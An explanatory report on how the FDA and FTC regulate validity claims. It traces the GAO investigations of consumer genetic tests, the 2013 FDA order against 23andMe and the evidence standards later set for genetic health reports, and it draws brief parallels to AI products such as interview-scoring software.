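# Regulating validity claims in consumer genetic tests and consumer AI products

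## What a validity claim is, and which US agencies can act on it

A validity claim is a seller's statement that a product correctly measures, detects or predicts something. A company that sells DNA tests makes one when it tells buyers that a saliva sample will reveal their risk of Parkinson's disease. A software company makes one when it advertises that its program can detect whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay. Buyers can rarely check such claims. Someone told they have a raised genetic risk may wait decades to see whether they develop the disease, and even then one person's outcome is little evidence of whether the risk estimate was accurate.

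Two US federal agencies handle most regulation of validity claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many diagnostic tests, and can require a company to submit evidence before selling one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising in most industries, usually after a product is on sale. Both have acted against companies that sold genetic tests directly to consumers, and the FTC has since turned to products marketed as artificial intelligence (AI).

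### Three questions about a test

Geneticists distinguish three things that the everyday word "accurate" can cover, defined here as in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Regulation of Genetic Tests*. Analytical validity is how consistently and correctly a test detects whether a particular genetic variant is present. Clinical validity is how well that variant is linked to the presence, absence or risk of a disease. Clinical utility is whether the result helps patients and their doctors with diagnosis, treatment or prevention, and so leads to better health. The terms go back to a federal advisory committee on genetic testing. According to *Introduction to ACCE*, a model process for evaluating new genetic tests later built on them and added ethical, legal and social implications as a fourth component.

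A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A laboratory can read a variant perfectly even if the variant has nothing to do with the disease on the report. For this reason, the National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) warns in its glossary that analytic accuracy does not imply clinical significance. Two companies can also read the same person's DNA correctly and return different results for the same disease, because they look for different variants or disagree about what a variant means.

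The same questions apply to products unrelated to medicine. For example, an employer might buy software that scores recorded job interviews and gives candidates credit for smiling, on the theory that smiling shows enthusiasm.

- Analytical validity: does the software detect a smile? Researchers could have trained people label the same recordings and compare the answers. The human labels would then be the reference standard, meaning the trusted method or fact against which one checks a product's answers.
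- Validity of the inference, the counterpart of clinical validity: does a smile in an interview show enthusiasm for the job, and not nerves or good manners? A reference standard is much harder to find here, since nobody can observe enthusiasm directly.
- Usefulness, the counterpart of clinical utility: do employers who hire on the score end up with better workers than they would have hired without it? To find out, someone has to follow the people hired and measure their work.

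A vendor could truthfully report a very high success rate at detecting smiles, and an employer could easily take that figure as an answer to all three questions.

The federal government divides oversight of genetic tests among agencies. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services certify clinical laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Inspectors look at procedures and staff qualifications, and some tests are subject to proficiency testing. This process covers only analytical validity. The FDA oversees clinical validity, but only for the tests it chooses to review. NHGRI reports that there is no formal federal plan to regulate clinical utility and notes that health insurers typically judge it when they decide what to pay for.

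### The FDA: evidence before sale

The FDA's authority over a product depends much more on the purpose for which a company sells it than on the technology. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other medical purposes, and the agency can infer that intent from labels and advertising. According to FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests*, the agency does not review ancestry tests and generally does not review low-risk "wellness" tests, such as those that predict athletic ability, but it generally does review tests with moderate- or high-risk medical purposes. A company could therefore use the same saliva sample and machine to produce two reports, and face no FDA review for the one on ancestry but come under device law for the one on disease risk.

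Once a product counts as a device, the FDA classifies it by risk. Class I devices need only general controls, the basic duties that apply to all devices. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are conditions the FDA sets for all products of a given type. Class III, the highest-risk class, normally requires premarket approval, in which the company must show that its own device is safe and effective.

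Many class II devices reach the market through a shorter process called clearance. The company files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after its section of the statute, showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. A new type of device has no predicate, because nothing like it was on the market before Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 and the FDA has not since put anything like it in class I or II. The statute automatically places such a device in class III, even if its risks are low.

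In 1997 Congress added an alternative to full premarket approval, the "de novo" request. The FDA explained in guidance to companies that the aim was to avoid spending the agency's and manufacturers' resources on full approval for devices that lesser controls could make safe. At first, a company could make the request only after filing a 510(k) and failing. Since 2012, companies have been able to make it directly, according to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*.

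FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* outlines the process. The company states the intended use, proposes class I or II, and explains why general controls, alone or with special controls, would give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for that use. It supplies laboratory data, any relevant clinical data, and a comparison of probable benefits and risks. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. If it grants the request, the company may sell the device, the FDA publishes a new classification with any special controls, and later companies can use the device as their predicate. The first company's evidence therefore influences the rules for later companies. The FDA created the special controls for consumer genetic health reports through this process.

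If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the company may not legally sell it. The company has to show that the test works, so the FDA can decline because the data are insufficient, without proving that the test fails.

For consumer tests, FDA reviewers look at analytical validity, clinical validity, the company's claims, and whether a lay person can understand the instructions and the result without a doctor's help. The FDA does not list clinical utility as a separate criterion, but weighing benefits against risks in a de novo request comes close to assessing it.

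### The FTC: deception and the duty to hold evidence

The FTC does not need to sort products into types first. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the agency applies it to juice, software and DNA tests alike. In a letter to Congress that still serves as its policy statement, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
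2. The agency judges it from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Where a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the standard is a reasonable member of that group.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice. The agency presumes this for express claims, for claims that significantly involve health or safety, and for claims about a product's central characteristics.

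The agency considers an advertisement's overall impression, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. It generally ignores puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. It also looks closely before bringing a case over cheap, frequently bought goods that consumers can easily evaluate, because a seller who lies about those loses repeat business. Validity claims about genetic tests are different, because people tend to buy a test once and have no easy way to find out that it was wrong.

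Under a separate doctrine, an advertising claim violates Section 5 if the seller has no reasonable basis for it, even if the claim is true. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, recounts how the FTC announced this rule in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision. The reasoning is that an objective claim also implies that the seller has grounds for it. If the seller has none, that implied claim is false even when the product works.

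The FTC's policy statement on advertising substantiation (FTC, 1984) restated the rule that a seller must have its evidence before it publishes a claim. Later studies do not excuse a seller that lacked evidence, though the agency may consider them when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, and how broad an order should be. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof ("tests prove"), the seller must have at least that much. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the six *Pfizer* factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

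A dispute over pomegranate juice turned on how much evidence a health claim needs. POM Wonderful advertised that its juice and supplements could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It publicised a fall of up to 30 percent in a measure of arterial plaque, from a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine did not. It left out two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, that had found no significant difference. The FTC held the company liable, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Circuit Judge Srinivasan, 2015).

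The opinion relies on a distinction between efficacy claims and establishment claims. An efficacy claim is a claim that a product works, and the *Pfizer* factors determine what evidence the seller needs. An establishment claim is a claim that science has shown the product to work. For an establishment claim, the seller must have whatever specific proof the advertisement mentions or, if the advertisement only uses general words like "medically proven", enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community. The FTC had found that experts would want at least one randomized controlled trial for the disease claims at issue, whichever kind of claim they were, and the court agreed. POM objected that trials cost too much. Srinivasan answered that a company without a trial can make a smaller claim and clearly disclose the limits of its research.

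The court ruled against the FTC on one point, the requirement that POM have two randomized trials before making any future disease claim. It reduced the requirement to one trial on First Amendment grounds. Always requiring two would have kept a true and useful claim from consumers even if one large, excellent trial had established it, and the FTC's own experts had called for two trials only for heart disease.

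For products that detect things, *POM* is more useful for its method of matching evidence to a claim than for the number of trials it discusses. A randomized trial tests whether something improves health. To test whether software recognises a smile, experts would more naturally compare its output with a reference standard on a fair sample of recordings. If the vendor also promises better hires, it is making a causal claim, and there is again a case for a controlled comparison.

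### Orders, penalties and refunds

Most companies that the FTC accuses of deception settle. The company signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge it in court. The agency then takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final (FTC, 2025). A final order binds the company, and a federal court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025).

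Crowell & Moring's *The D.C. Circuit's POM Wonderful Decision* explains that FTC orders usually restrict a wider range of advertising than the agency challenged, and may require stronger evidence for future claims than other advertisers need. Lawyers call this "fencing in". Such terms usually last 20 years, according to Natural Products Insider's *The POM/FTC Court of Appeals Decision*. Like the FDA's special controls, they specify what evidence a claim needs, but they bind only the company under the order.

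The FTC's weakest power is its power to obtain money. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains that the agency normally cannot get civil penalties from a company just for running a deceptive advertisement; the company must have broken an FTC rule or an existing order. The exception is that if the FTC has ruled in a litigated case that a practice is deceptive, it can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. It establishes their knowledge by sending them notice of the ruling.

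In April 2023 the FTC (2023) sent such notices to about 670 companies that market over-the-counter drugs, homeopathic products, supplements and functional foods. According to Mondaq's *FTC Sends Notice of Potential Penalties to Approximately 670 Companies*, the listed practices included claiming to treat a serious disease without at least one well-controlled human trial. The tactic may not hold up in court. FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Asserts Its Penalty Offense Authority (Again)* objects that the agency cited cases from 1974 to 2017 without explaining how they related to the companies that got the letters. The FTC also cannot base these notices on consent orders, because they settle cases without a litigated ruling. If it settles nearly every case against a new kind of product, it therefore builds up few or no rulings to use against the next seller.

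A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to get refunds for consumers. The FTC had routinely gone straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of its statute, which provides for injunctions, and also asked for money. Courts broadly allowed this until a federal appeals court reversed its own precedent in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise restitution or disgorgement. The justices reasoned that an injunction concerns future conduct and that Congress had provided for consumer redress in Section 19, with conditions.

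Those conditions are hard to meet. Unless the company broke a trade rule, the FTC must first win a final administrative order, wait out any appeals, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A seller that sincerely believed in an untested product could violate Section 5 and owe its customers nothing. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement. Three marketing firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI claim, in orders that the FTC (2026) made final in August 2026. In October 2026 Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced a bill meant to give the agency more tools (*Schakowsky, Castor Introduce Legislation to Modernize FTC and Strengthen Consumer Protections*, 2026).

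| | FDA, device law | FTC, deception law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The seller intends the product for a medical purpose | The seller makes a material claim that is likely to mislead |
| Timing | Before sale, for the devices that the FDA reviews | Usually after the claim appears, although the seller must already hold its evidence |
| Who must show what | The company must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | The FTC must show that the seller made the claim and that it was false, misleading or without a reasonable basis |
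| Remedy | No lawful sale without authorisation; warning letters; seizure or injunction through the courts | An order on future claims; penalties for breaking it; refunds by settlement or under Section 19 |

The interview software falls only in the right-hand column because hiring is not a medical purpose. Its vendor can sell it without showing anyone a study, and the evidence the vendor must have depends on what it advertises. If the vendor claims only that the software detects smiles, it needs evidence only for that, unless the advertisement as a whole would lead a reasonable employer to believe that the smiles identify good workers.

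## From undercover purchases to the order that stopped 23andMe, 2006 to 2013

In 2006 genetic tests existed for nearly 1,000 diseases and conditions, but the FDA had reviewed only about a dozen of the tests. The agency mainly reviewed test kits that manufacturers sold to laboratories, and laboratories made most genetic tests in-house. Some companies had begun to sell tests over the internet with no doctor involved. The Senate's Special Committee on Aging asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, whether those companies' claims were legitimate.

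GAO investigators bought 14 tests, at $89 to $395 each, from four websites that promised diet and lifestyle advice based on the customer's genes. In *Nutrigenetic Testing*, Gregory Kutz (2006), the official in charge, told the committee that 12 of the DNA samples came from one nine-month-old girl and two from an unrelated 48-year-old man. On the questionnaires, the investigators described 14 adults of different ages, weights and habits. All 14 reports listed health risks in language so vague that it could apply to anyone. Three of the sites gave different advice for the baby's DNA depending on the questionnaire. They told "smokers" to stop smoking and people who had never smoked to keep avoiding it. Two sites also recommended supplements, a trade that the FTC later pursued. One charged about $1,200 a year for pills that experts likened to a $35 multivitamin.

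### Forty tests from four companies

The next companies to enter the market had better reputations. From 2007, 23andMe and a few competitors offered estimates of a customer's risk of common diseases, at first for about $1,000. *Time* magazine named 23andMe's test its 2008 invention of the year.

*Physician Participation in Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (Schleckser, 2013) describes how the 23andMe service worked. The customer spat into a tube and posted it to a laboratory, which read the DNA at more than a million preselected positions. At these positions, people commonly differ by a single chemical letter, a difference called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. Reading only those positions is much cheaper than sequencing a whole genome, but it misses variation elsewhere. To estimate disease risk from the readings, the companies relied on published studies that compared the DNA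 of people with and without the disease. If a variant was more common among the patients, a company could use it as a marker of risk.

At Congress's request, the GAO investigated again. It chose four companies that journalists and scientific publications often cited as credible, and bought ten tests from each, at $299 to $999 per test. *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (Kutz 2010) reports that five volunteers each supplied two DNA samples for every company, one with the donor's true details and one with an invented profile. For example, a 37-year-old white woman also appeared as a 68-year-old African American woman with diabetes. The investigators sorted the companies' predictions for 15 diseases into below average, average and above average, and compared them. They also phoned the companies, posing as customers, and consulted outside geneticists, chiefly James Evans of the University of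 North Carolina.

Using only the true profiles, the GAO found that the companies contradicted one another on 11 of the 15 diseases for the first donor, and on 9, 12, 10 and 9 for the other four. Kutz presented these results to a House subcommittee on 22 July 2010. He also named the four companies and disclosed that he was Donor 3, according to the hearing transcript, *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing and the Consequences to the Public Health* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013).

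| Donor and condition | 23andMe | deCODE Genetics | Pathway Genomics | Navigenics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 1, leukemia | Above average | Below average | Average | Not tested |
| Donor 2, type 1 diabetes | Above average | Above average | Below average | Not tested |
| Donor 3, prostate cancer | Average | Average | Below average | Above average |
| Donor 3, high blood pressure | Average | Below average | Above average | Not tested |
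| Donor 4, atrial fibrillation | Below average | Below average | Average | Average |

The contradictions add up to 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. At the hearing the chairman, Bart Stupak, asked Kutz to confirm that 68 percent of the findings were wrong, and Kutz answered that they differed. The GAO recorded a contradiction even if one company said "average" and another "below average". Only two of Donor 1's eleven contradictions, those for leukemia and type 1 diabetes, had one company placing her above average and another below.

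The finding that drew the most attention concerned Donor 4, who had received a pacemaker 13 years earlier to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Two of the companies reported that his risk of developing it was below average, and one of them, 23andMe, also rated it "average" in a second report. The mismatch is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, because some people with a below-average risk will still get the disease, and the GAO's own experts said such mismatches were to be expected. They worried more about how customers would react. Someone with a strong family history of heart disease might take a below-average result as a reason to be less careful, though family history was still the most consistent predictor of common chronic diseases. One expert said the companies would predict best if they collected the customer's family history and threw away the DNA.

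The companies also had little to offer customers who were not of European descent, because most of the published studies covered only people who were. 23andMe gave the fictitious African American woman a result based on her race for one disease out of 15. deCODE gave a fictitious Asian customer results for six, and Pathway gave a fictitious African American man results for three. Navigenics sent results that applied only to Europeans for ten of the 15. Three of the four companies asked about race or ethnicity before taking payment, but none clearly warned these buyers of the limitation beforehand. deCODE and Pathway gave refunds when the GAO asked.

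### Why the companies disagreed

No two of the companies used exactly the same markers. For prostate cancer, 23andMe tested five and Navigenics 18. Such differences can lead two companies to opposite results even when both read the DNA correctly and apply the published research faithfully. In a made-up example, a man carries two variants that each raise his risk by 20 percent and three that each lower it by 15 percent, and the effects multiply. A company that tests for only the first two calculates 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, or 44 percent above average. A company that tests for all five calculates 1.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.88, or 12 percent below average.

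23andMe's *GAO Studies Science Non-Scientifically* (2010), a rebuttal published the day after the hearing, listed further reasons why companies' results disagreed. Companies used different statistical models and required different amounts of research before including a marker. New discoveries also arrived faster than companies could update their products. 23andMe compared its results with two publicly available, clinically valid calculators of heart disease risk that give the same person different answers.

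The comparison is fair up to a point. Two sound risk estimates can differ, because each applies to people who share a particular set of known characteristics. But showing that an estimate is sound requires following a large group and checking whether people with "above average" results fall ill more often. 23andMe itself described the heart calculators as clinically validated. The GAO's experts thought the science behind the genetic predictions was too unsettled for anyone to say which of the four companies was most accurate, though all four claimed to be better than their competitors.

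The GAO could not settle the question with five donors. Kutz stressed that his team had not done a rigorous scientific study, that any consumer could have made the same observations, and that the findings applied only to the companies investigated. But the purchases did show that a buyer could get a different answer by choosing a different company, and had no way to tell which to believe.

23andMe also objected, correctly, that the GAO had found no fault with its raw genetic data. The dispute was mostly about clinical validity. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the technology was moving faster than the science of interpreting its results. Analytical validity was also open to question. That June, a laboratory error had led 96 of 23andMe's customers to see the wrong genetic data, according to *Consuming Genomics* (Spector-Bagdady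 and Pike, 2014).

23andMe's stronger complaint was that the GAO had presented its other findings in a way that lumped the company together with frauds. Investigators had contacted 15 companies in all and found deceptive or questionable marketing at ten, including invented athlete endorsements and claims to predict which sports a child would excel at. Kutz himself told the subcommittee that he did not think the four main companies were committing fraud, because they believed in what they were selling.

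### The FDA's letters of 2010

The FDA had begun to act before the hearing. Pathway Genomics had been selling its test online, and in May 2010 it announced that it would sell its saliva kit in more than 6,000 Walgreens drugstores. On 10 May the FDA wrote to Pathway that the kit appeared to be a medical device and that the agency had no record of clearing or approving it. A House committee sent questions nine days later, and MIT Technology Review's *Consumer Genetic Tests Under Scrutiny* (2010) reported that the questions prompted Walgreens to postpone the launch. Walgreens eventually dropped the plan.

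On 10 June the FDA wrote to five more companies, this time stating outright that their tests were devices. Four of them (23andMe, Navigenics, deCODE and Knome) sold genetic reports to consumers, and the fifth, Illumina, made the equipment that 23andMe and deCODE used. The FDA sent 14 more letters in July and three in May 2011, for a total of 23.

These were "untitled letters", a milder form of notice than a warning letter. The FDA invited the companies to meet and did not tell them to stop selling. Alberto Gutierrez, who headed the FDA office responsible for diagnostic tests, said it would be unfair to pull the products when the agency had not clearly told the companies that they needed permission. He explained the delay by saying that the companies' advertising had been very vague three years earlier and now covered responses to particular drugs and risks of particular diseases. Shuren gave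 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce a similar history, in which one company had reported on 17 conditions in 2008 and now reported on more than 100. He conceded that the FDA should have acted sooner, and argued that its inaction had discouraged traditional manufacturers, who expected to have to go through review, from entering the field.

Stupak produced a 2009 email in which a Pathway employee listed avoiding FDA rules on collection containers as an advantage of using a cheek swab instead of a saliva tube. Shuren answered that a swab would not necessarily avoid those rules. The FDA had generally left laboratory-developed tests alone, but it did not consider the companies' tests to be laboratory-developed because the companies did not design, make and run the whole test within one laboratory.

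The letters drove companies out of the consumer market, though none ordered a company to leave. Pathway and Navigenics began requiring a doctor's order. In 2012 the biotechnology company Amgen bought deCODE and Life Technologies bought Navigenics, and both brands left the consumer market. Schleckser called 23andMe, which by then charged $99, the undisputed market leader.

### The warning letter of 22 November 2013

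In July 2012, 23andMe became the first consumer genetics company to seek FDA clearance for health reports, though it still maintained that its service was not a device. It submitted 510(k)s covering several of its reports on 2 July and 4 September, and planned to submit another 100 tests by the end of the year.

Sixteen months later the FDA told 23andMe to stop selling its service. Gutierrez gave the agency's reasons in FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), addressed to the chief executive, Anne Wojcicki. He first explained why a saliva collection tube and an online report were a medical device. 23andMe's website advertised "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions" and called the service a "first step in prevention" that would help users take steps against diabetes, coronary heart disease and breast cancer. Those were medical purposes, so the service was a device. The company's terms of service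 described the product as for research, information and education only, but the FDA relied on the advertising.

The FDA had never classified most of the uses listed on 23andMe's website, so they fell into class III automatically. The company had neither a premarket approval nor a successful de novo request.

Gutierrez singled out two kinds of report as especially worrying. The first covered variants in the BRCA genes that greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A false positive could lead a woman to have preventive surgery or drug treatment she did not need, and a false negative could leave her unaware of a real danger. The second covered drug response, with warfarin as the main example. Too little of this blood thinner leaves a patient at risk of a clot and too much can cause bleeding, so doctors normally test the patient's blood and adjust the dose. The FDA feared that patients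 might change their own dose after reading a genetic report, which could injure or kill them if the result was wrong.

The FDA did not allege in either case that a 23andMe customer had been harmed or that any specific report was wrong. Gutierrez wrote that the agency still lacked "any assurance" that the company had analytically or clinically validated its service. Device law requires the seller to supply evidence of validity, so the FDA did not have to show harm or error.

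Much of the letter recounts the FDA's failed correspondence with 23andMe. FDA staff had worked with the company since July 2009 through more than 14 meetings and teleconferences, hundreds of emails and dozens of written communications. They had advised on study protocols and statistics, and suggested labelling changes that might make some uses suitable for class II. After the 2012 submissions, the FDA asked for more information in September and November. The company did not supply it, so the agency treated the submissions as withdrawn and explained this in March and May 2013. In January 2013, more than five years after it began selling the service, the company had written that it was still completing validation studies and only planning its labelling studies. The FDA heard nothing from 23andMe after May. Meanwhile, the company lengthened its list of conditions and launched television advertisements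 as part of a drive to reach one million customers by the end of the year.

The FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the service immediately until it had authorisation, and gave it 15 working days to reply. If the company did not correct the violations, the agency could seek seizure, an injunction or civil penalties.

Hank Greely, a law professor, thought 23andMe was to blame for the order. In Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe*, he wrote that the company seemed to have begun the regulatory process and then ignored the FDA while advertising more heavily. Some of his colleagues doubted that the FDA had jurisdiction over consumer genetic tests, but Greely expected that argument to lose in court because the statutory definition of a device covers any "article" that the seller intends for a medical use. He did not know why 23andMe had stopped communicating with the FDA.

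23andMe did not contest the FDA's letter and acknowledged that it had not met the agency's expectations on timing and communication. On 5 December 2013 it stopped giving health reports to new customers, including everyone who had bought the service since the date of the letter. A customer had already filed a class action in California five days after the letter, alleging that the company advertised health reports with no analytical or clinical validation. 23andMe kept selling ancestry reports and returning customers' raw data. It also went back to the FDA, which later authorised health reports under conditions that specified the evidence each one needed.

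### The right to know and the evidence of harm

When the FDA first asserted its authority in 2010, 23andMe replied that people have a right to know as much about their genes and bodies as they choose. One of the company's directors called the agency's actions "appallingly paternalistic". Its general counsel, Ashley Gould, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that she had seen no data or scientific literature showing that customers made harmful decisions because of their results. She added that the FDA had long allowed people to buy home tests for HIV, high cholesterol and pregnancy.

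Schleckser made the fullest case that critics had exaggerated the danger. She argued that customers understood their results, that the evidence did not show them taking drastic steps without consulting a doctor, and that early research had found no psychological harm. She thought that most doctors were poorly prepared to help, and that FTC action against misleading advertisers would serve consumers better than forcing them to go through a physician.

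Shuren and Evans both rejected the charge of paternalism. Shuren said that the FDA supported people having their genetic information if it was accurate, scientifically supported and understandable. Evans agreed that people deserve access to their genomes but said that they also deserve an honest account of what the results mean. He pointed out that the companies advertised control over one's future health while printing disclaimers on their reports that nothing in them was medical advice. He thought that the advertising contradicted the disclaimers and that the disclaimers were true.

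The right to know is a good argument against requiring a doctor's permission, the rule Schleckser was attacking. It is a much weaker argument against requiring sellers to validate their reports, because a customer learns nothing about her genes from a wrong or baseless risk estimate. Gould's examples support this distinction. Consumers can buy home HIV tests without a doctor, but the FDA reviewed those tests first. The 2013 order also let 23andMe's customers keep access to their own data and removed only the company's medical interpretation of it.

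The evidence on harm is harder to weigh, partly because the FDA's side had few documented cases from consumer tests. In 2010 Gutierrez told the *Washington Post* of people who had had their ovaries removed after questionable results, but he said in another interview that those cases involved invalid laboratory tests, not tests sold to consumers. The studies on the other side were early, and 23andMe had only about 50,000 customers in 2010. Most of them would have received modest changes in their risk of common diseases, and their calm is weak evidence of what a woman would do after a false BRCA result. Only a small number of customers would receive such a result, so a survey of ordinary buyers could easily miss the harm that most concerned the FDA. Researchers have since collected better evidence on how well consumers understand their reports, and the FDA made such evidence a condition of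 later authorisations.

The companies' two main defences also conflicted. Vance Vanier, the head of Navigenics and an emergency physician, told the subcommittee that genetic information motivates people to look after their health. One of the GAO's experts had already said there was no evidence at the time that customers had improved their health. The expert added that if the results did change behaviour, they would also encourage bad habits in people who learned that their risk was low. A report that nobody acts on does little harm but has little medical value, and if people do act on it, its accuracy matters a great deal.

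Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee and had asked for the GAO investigation, asked Shuren whether it would be a good result if the price of FDA review put every company out of business. Shuren said he wanted companies to do this work if their tests were accurate and understandable, and described a cheaper process the FDA was considering. A company would show that its laboratory method worked on a sample of the variants it tested. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health would then convene experts to decide which links between genes and diseases were well enough established, and any company with a validated method could report those links without a new application.

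By the end of 2013 the consumer market had shrunk roughly as Waxman had feared. Customers could still take their raw data to websites that interpret it, and Spector-Bagdady and Pike argued that these services were the next problem for the FDA. A website that never handles saliva and only explains what is already known about a person's variants looks more like a publisher than a device manufacturer, and they expected any attempt to regulate one to face serious First Amendment scrutiny. They recommended that the FDA concentrate on the interpretations with the most dangerous consequences, such as breast cancer risk, and leave low-risk ones, such as earwax type, unregulated.

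## The conditions on which the FDA let genetic health reports return

23andMe returned to the health market in 2015 with a single report, which the FDA had authorised. It told customers whether they carried a variant for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder that stunts growth and greatly raises the risk of cancer. A child develops the disorder only after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. A carrier has one faulty copy and stays healthy, so the report was relevant to the customer's future children and gave no estimate of the customer's own risk.

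The studies behind the report were small, but they covered saliva collection, laboratory testing and customers' understanding of the results. According to the European Society for Medical Oncology's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test*, 23andMe tested 123 samples at two laboratories and 105 at two more. It asked 295 people who had never seen its collection kit to follow the instructions and provide a usable sample. Another 302 people, recruited at random to resemble the US population, read the test instructions and results. *23andMe Personal Genome Service*, from Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA device records, shows that the FDA then required similar evidence for later carrier tests, including more than 99 percent agreement with DNA sequencing and a study of users' comprehension.

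### From one carrier report to drug response

23andMe asked the FDA in June 2016, through the de novo process, to authorise ten reports on customers' own health, and the FDA did so on 6 April 2017. The reports cover late-onset Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, celiac disease, harmful blood clots, iron overload, a deficiency that damages the lungs and liver, and four rarer conditions. Each tests for one to three variants and carries a statement that it does not describe the customer's overall risk. In 2013 the company had advertised reports on 254 diseases and conditions, and many of those reports combined several weak markers into one estimate.

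The order that granted the request, FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017), set the special controls for every product of this type, at 21 CFR 866.5950 in the federal regulations. It also barred companies from using the new class for four purposes:

- prenatal testing
- predicting cancer, where a result might lead to screening, procedures or treatments that could themselves cause harm
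- predicting how a person will respond to a drug
- reporting variants that make a disease all but certain in anyone who inherits a single copy

Cancer and drug response were the two uses that most worried the FDA when it ordered 23andMe off the market. On 6 March 2018 it authorised a report on three variants in the BRCA genes that are most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. On 31 October that year it authorised reports on drug response.

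The conditions for drug-response reports are the most cautious of the four sets. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Pharmacogenetic Assessment System* (2025), a company must warn customers not to stop or change any medication because of a result. It must also state prominently that the result is preliminary and that an independent test must confirm it before anyone makes a medical decision. A company can omit the confirmation statement if its laboratory data for every variant in the report are strong enough to support clinical decisions. The FDA cleared a further submission for 23andMe's drug-response reports in August 2020.

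| FDA decision | What it authorised | Does the FDA review later reports of the same type before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Carrier status for Bloom syndrome | No, within limits, since November 2017 |
| 6 April 2017 | Ten health-risk reports | No, within limits, once the company has passed one review |
| 6 March 2018 | Three BRCA variants | Yes |
| 31 October 2018 | Drug response | Yes |

The FDA did not publish the 2018 classifications in the Federal Register until 21 August 2025. The delay made little legal difference to 23andMe, because each classification took effect on the day the FDA sent the company its order. But for seven years competitors could not find the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations, where companies normally look for them.

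### Reading the DNA correctly

The 2017 special controls begin with analytical validity. For each variant, the company must compare its readings with bidirectional Sanger sequencing, an established method that reads a stretch of DNA letter by letter from both ends and serves as the reference standard. The company must calculate agreement separately for people with no copies, one copy and two copies of the variant. If agreement is below 99 percent for any of these genotypes, the company may not report the variant.

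The minimum number of samples depends on how common the variant is in the relevant population.

| Genotype of the sample | Frequency of the variant | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | Any | 20 |
| One copy | Above 0.1 percent | 20 |
| One copy | 0.1 percent or less | 3 |
| Two copies | 2 percent or more | 20 |
| Two copies | 0.5 to under 2 percent | 10 |
| Two copies | Under 0.5 percent | 3; if the company finds none to test, it may not report two-copy results |

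With numbers this small, a test that misread one carrier in ten would still have a 73 percent chance of getting three out of three right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Larger samples also leave doubt. Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of its 2017 decision, reports that 23andMe correctly read all 68 samples with one copy of a common blood-clotting variant, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 94.7 to 100 percent. In the special controls, the FDA treats a small study with a perfect score mainly as a check for systematic error, such as a chemical probe that misreads the same variant every time. To allow for random error, the company must estimate the error rate of the whole chip, which reads more than 500,000 positions.

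Under a 99 percent threshold, a single error is also enough to fail a study of fewer than 100 samples. In 2023 the FDA cleared 23andMe to add 41 variants to its BRCA report. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records one wrong reading, for a variant that 23andMe had tested on 109 carriers, and that variant narrowly passed. The company had tested each of the other variants on between 4 and 31 carriers, so one error would have disqualified any of them.

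Even real 99 percent accuracy can mislead customers if a variant is rare. Suppose that 1 person in 400 carries a variant, and that the test is right for 99 percent of carriers and 99 percent of non-carriers. Among 40,000 customers there are 100 carriers, and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly reports the variant in 1 percent of the 39,900 non-carriers, which is 399 people. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is therefore

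99 / (99 + 399) ≈ 20 percent.

Four out of five customers who test positive for the variant do not have it. If 1 person in 10 carried the variant, about 92 percent of the same test's positive results would be correct.

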